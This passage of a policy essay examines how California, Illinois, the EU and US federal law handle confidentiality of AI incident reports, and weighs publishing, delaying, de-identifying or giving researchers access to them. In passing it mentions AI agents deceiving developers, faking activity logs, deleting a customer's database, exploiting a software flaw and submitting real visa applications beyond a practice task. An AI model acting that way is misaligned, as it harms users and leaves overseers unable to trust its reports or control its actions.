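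Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. Sharing is optional, so a legislator who wants to know whether the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow has no right under the act to see the reports. The act doesn't mention sharing with other states, although New York and Illinois will soon receive reports on many of the same incidents.

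From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the last report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing. CalMatters points out that anonymizing the report will hide which models were involved.

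The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor, but SB 53 does not explicitly require Cal OES to publish it. An earlier version of the bill would have had the Attorney General publish the summary, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The report will probably become public, because California's online register of agency reports has a space for a link to each report.

As of early December 2026, the first report does not appear to have come out. The State of California's register entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a due date of January 1, 2027 and showed no filing in August. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* did not list the report that month either.

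The total will cover incidents that Cal OES *reviewed* during the period, so an incident from December 2026 could first appear in the 2028 report. Cal OES may choose not to review reports submitted by members of the public, so a fall in the total could mean fewer incidents or fewer reviews. Readers won't be able to tell which unless Cal OES also publishes the number of reports it received.

The Attorney General must also begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by the same date, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These could serve as a rough check on companies' incident reports. If employees made a dozen complaints in a year when companies reported no incidents, that would be a good reason to investigate, though it would not prove under-reporting, since an employee can warn about a danger that never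 becomes an incident.

### Illinois and internal-use assessments

Illinois's law is more restrictive as written. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General pass incident reports to the same kinds of recipients as in California, but gives them no similar power for whistleblower reports or internal-use assessments. It also limits access to the assessments to staff with a specific need to know. It does not expressly ban sharing them with the federal government, but a cautious official would probably assume that this is not allowed.

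Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits because internal-use assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which states often lack the expertise to act on. An assessment might describe a model that deceived its developer without causing a reportable incident. In their view, that information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

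The act also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers from the state's records law. The developer must describe in the public, redacted copy what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. Readers should then at least be able to tell whether a gap concerns, for example, network security or the company's handling of an incident.

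Illinois doesn't have to produce its first annual report until January 1, 2029, two years after the act takes effect. The delay is frustrating, but a two-year total would be slightly less affected by chance than a one-year total.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential information they obtain in their work. This includes trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as anything whose release could harm inspections, criminal or administrative proceedings, or public and national security. Article 55 applies the same rules to reports about the most capable general-purpose models.

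Authorities can still exchange information with one another and issue warnings. If a fault in a hiring system appeared in Belgium, the Belgian authority could alert its French counterpart and warn employers. Stricter rules apply to some systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. If disclosing information about such a system would endanger security, an authority that received it in confidence from another must first consult that other authority and the system's user. The exchange does not include sensitive operational data.

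Regulators outside the EU can receive confidential information if they have an agreement with the Commission or a member state that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States seek such an agreement, because the AI Office may receive reports about American developers that no American agency has. Neither side is required to make an agreement, and one would not give the public access to the information.

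**No provision of the AI Act appears to require anyone to publish incident statistics.** The Commission must publish an evaluation of the Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, but the evaluation doesn't have to include incident totals. Researchers can request documents under the EU's general access law, which has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations unless an overriding public interest favours release.

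Article 78 allows the Commission to publish more than it must. Commission spokespeople confirmed in 2026 that OpenAI had filed a report, so they evidently did not consider the existence of a filing to be secret. A yearly count of reports by type of harm would usually reveal less than that confirmation did.

The article also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion protects companies and individuals, but a researcher who wanted to reclassify ten years of incidents under a new definition might find only the old totals. Authorities could prevent this by keeping an anonymised table of basic facts about each incident.

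### The trade-secret exemption in US federal law

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. For decades, if companies had been forced to submit information, courts generally let agencies withhold it only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to obtain in future.

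The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop received from the government's food-assistance programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

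Suppose a developer sends a federal agency the log of an incident in which its agent deleted a customer's database. The log would embarrass the developer but give its rivals little they could use. Before *Argus Leader*, the agency might well have had to release it. Now the agency can probably withhold it if the developer normally keeps such logs private and the agency promised to do the same. A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to identify a foreseeable harm before withholding a record, but judges have disagreed about what that means for commercial information since the ruling.

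This matters more now that federal agencies are asking for AI incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a White House task force's announcement in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The same month, three agencies published voluntary practices that include channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the government. The exemption would probably cover much of what companies submit. It would be harder to apply to an agency's own count of submissions, but the records law doesn't require an agency to produce a count it hasn't already made.

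### Redactions in crash reports

A company may claim only three fields in NHTSA's crash reports as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written narrative. The rest of the form shows that a crash happened, roughly where, and how badly anyone was hurt. But a reader may need the narrative to tell whether the car drove into a cyclist or the cyclist rode into the car.

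How much information is withheld depends on the company. Teoh and colleagues found a usable narrative for almost every Level 4 crash they examined, but Tesla has routinely redacted its narratives. In 2025, Tesla asked a federal court to stop NHTSA from releasing withheld crash data to the Washington Post, which had sued for it. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software worked. That may be true, but a safety researcher would need the same data to tell whether an update made the cars safer.

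### The FDA's hidden summary reports

The FDA kept a far larger set of records out of public view without relying on trade secret protection. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers report familiar device problems in periodic summaries instead of individual reports. The summaries were meant to save time, but they went into an internal database instead of the public one, MAUDE.

Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For 2016, the public database, MAUDE, showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal database held nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have seen less than 1% of the combined total. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released data on about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999. The malfunction summaries it now accepts appear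 in MAUDE.

Arnold and Llerena's proposal to let AI companies combine some incident reports could create the same problem. An agency that accepts combined reports should therefore put them in the same public dataset as the individual ones.

### Three incidents at six companies

Removing company names from a report does not always hide their identities, especially when there are few companies. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers registered there, so readers will know most of the companies a report could be about.

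Suppose six companies must report incidents, and three occur in a year. The table shows three ways an agency could publish them.

| Level of detail | What the agency publishes (invented) | What a reader could work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type and month | February: one deception. June: one loss of control with injury. September: one loss of control with injury. | In June, a newspaper reported that Company D's agent had injured a warehouse worker, so the June incident is almost certainly Company D's. |
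| Type only | One deception, two losses of control with injury | Only Companies B and D make agents that control machinery, so one or both probably had the injuries. |
| Total only | Three incidents | Almost nothing about who was responsible or what went wrong |

A reader who sees only the total can't tell which of 56 possible ways the three incidents were divided among the six companies. One company might have had all three, or three companies might have had one each. The reader also can't tell whether anyone was hurt. The companies can infer more from the total because they know their own counts. If Company D reported two of the incidents, it knows that one of its competitors reported the third.

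Statistical agencies often protect confidentiality by suppressing small counts. To protect patients' privacy, the agency that runs Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, generally bars researchers from publishing counts from 1 to 10. Under that rule, an agency that received three AI incident reports could not publish even the total. The rule is also harder to justify for AI companies, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has a much weaker claim to anonymity than a patient.

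A broader reporting trigger would help. In September 2026, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials for advice on extending the definition of a critical safety incident to a range of loss-of-control events. If the extension raised the total from 3 to 60 incidents, a table dividing them by four types and 12 months would still average only 1.25 incidents per cell. Using four types and two half-years would raise the average to 7.5, enough to be informative while making most incidents harder to trace.

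### The case for secrecy

The main reason to keep incident reports confidential is to encourage companies to be candid. Hoefer points out that a frank report may state exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A legal duty to report doesn't remove this problem. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement", so a company worried about lawsuits could comply with a few bland sentences. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, argues for creating a reporting system through legislation partly because a law can guarantee confidentiality.

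Security can justify withholding some details, at least temporarily. The Hugging Face breach began when OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Publishing a full description before the flaw was fixed could have helped criminals use it against other companies.

The trade-secret argument is weaker for most incident data. An incident's date, the number of people hurt and the type of safeguard that failed reveal little about how to build a competing model. A root cause analysis might reveal more, because it could describe a company's training methods or monitoring system in detail.

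### The case for publication

Outsiders can help officials understand an incident. Arnold and Llerena report that academics, policy specialists, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors examined the public facts about the Hugging Face breach and raised many of the most useful questions. These people had facts to examine only because the two companies had chosen to publish an account.

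Other developers need the information too. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry. If one company discovers that its agents can fake their activity logs, its competitors may have to learn this from their own incidents. Voters also can't use a confidential filing to judge whether officials responded well. According to Singer and colleagues, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for future policy, but policy is difficult to debate when only a few officials can see the evidence.

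Secrecy also puts open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena warn that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that provide information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Publishing every company's reports would largely remove that disadvantage.

An agency can publish incident reports without making them usable as evidence in court. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on plane crashes, but federal law bars people from using those reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. They can still use the investigators' factual findings. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from legal liability. The protection would have to be narrow, because otherwise a company could avoid compensating people it injured by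 being the first to report their injuries.

### Delaying release

An agency could publish each report a year after the company fixed the fault. By then, the security risk should be much lower, and the model involved may be out of date. The delay would do less to encourage candour, because people in California generally have two years to sue over a personal injury, so a company could still be sued after its report was published. The delay would also make the data less useful as a warning. The agency could mostly avoid this problem by publishing the number and type of incidents promptly and delaying only the detailed accounts.

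### Removing identifying details

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* explains that the reports go to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and that NASA removes identifying information before anyone else sees them. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot describes filing a report and receiving limited immunity for an unintentional violation. The article describes aviation as a sound model for the Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would let AI companies share failures without every report leading to a lawsuit or enforcement action.

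Aviation reports are much easier to make anonymous because thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake. An account of a frontier model's failure may identify its developer even without a name, so an editor would also have to remove unusual details. For instance, Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website in 2026. According to Hoefer, a practice copy of the form had failed to load. An anonymous version might read: "An agent could not open a practice form, found the real one online and submitted it." This preserves the main lesson for other developers without mentioning visas or the department.

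Removing identifying details makes it harder to match an account to other reports of the same event or to follow one company over time. Because aviation reports are voluntary, NASA also warns against using their number to estimate how often problems occur. De-identified accounts are therefore better for learning about causes than for measuring trends.

### Giving researchers access

Vetted researchers could use secure computers to study the full reports, and officials could check their results before publication. The US Census Bureau already gives researchers access to confidential business data in this way. With the full reports, researchers could match incidents across agencies and look for under-reporting, neither of which is possible with anonymous summaries.

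SB 53 does not list researchers among those who may receive reports, so the Legislature would probably have to add them. Vetting them would be difficult because experts often move between research and industry. One adviser to Singer and colleagues' study of SB 53, for example, has since joined OpenAI. A ban on working for a developer during the research and for a year afterwards would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would discourage some of the best-qualified people.

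### Publishing an agency's own analysis

Officials could instead analyse the reports themselves and publish their findings. Suppose Cal OES stated that an outsider had noticed the problem before the developer in 9 of 14 incidents. That would reveal a weakness in companies' monitoring without naming anyone, whereas publishing only the number of incidents would not reveal it. SB 53's requirement for anonymised and aggregated information already seems to allow this, so it is probably the easiest remedy to adopt.

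Having an agency review confidential files and publish its conclusions depends on the agency having enough skilled staff, and an agency has little incentive to publish findings that make its own oversight look poor. An independent auditor could check a sample of the files against the published conclusions. Cal OES would also have to start asking who discovered each incident and when. Answering would take companies little effort, and the answers would rarely contain a trade secret.
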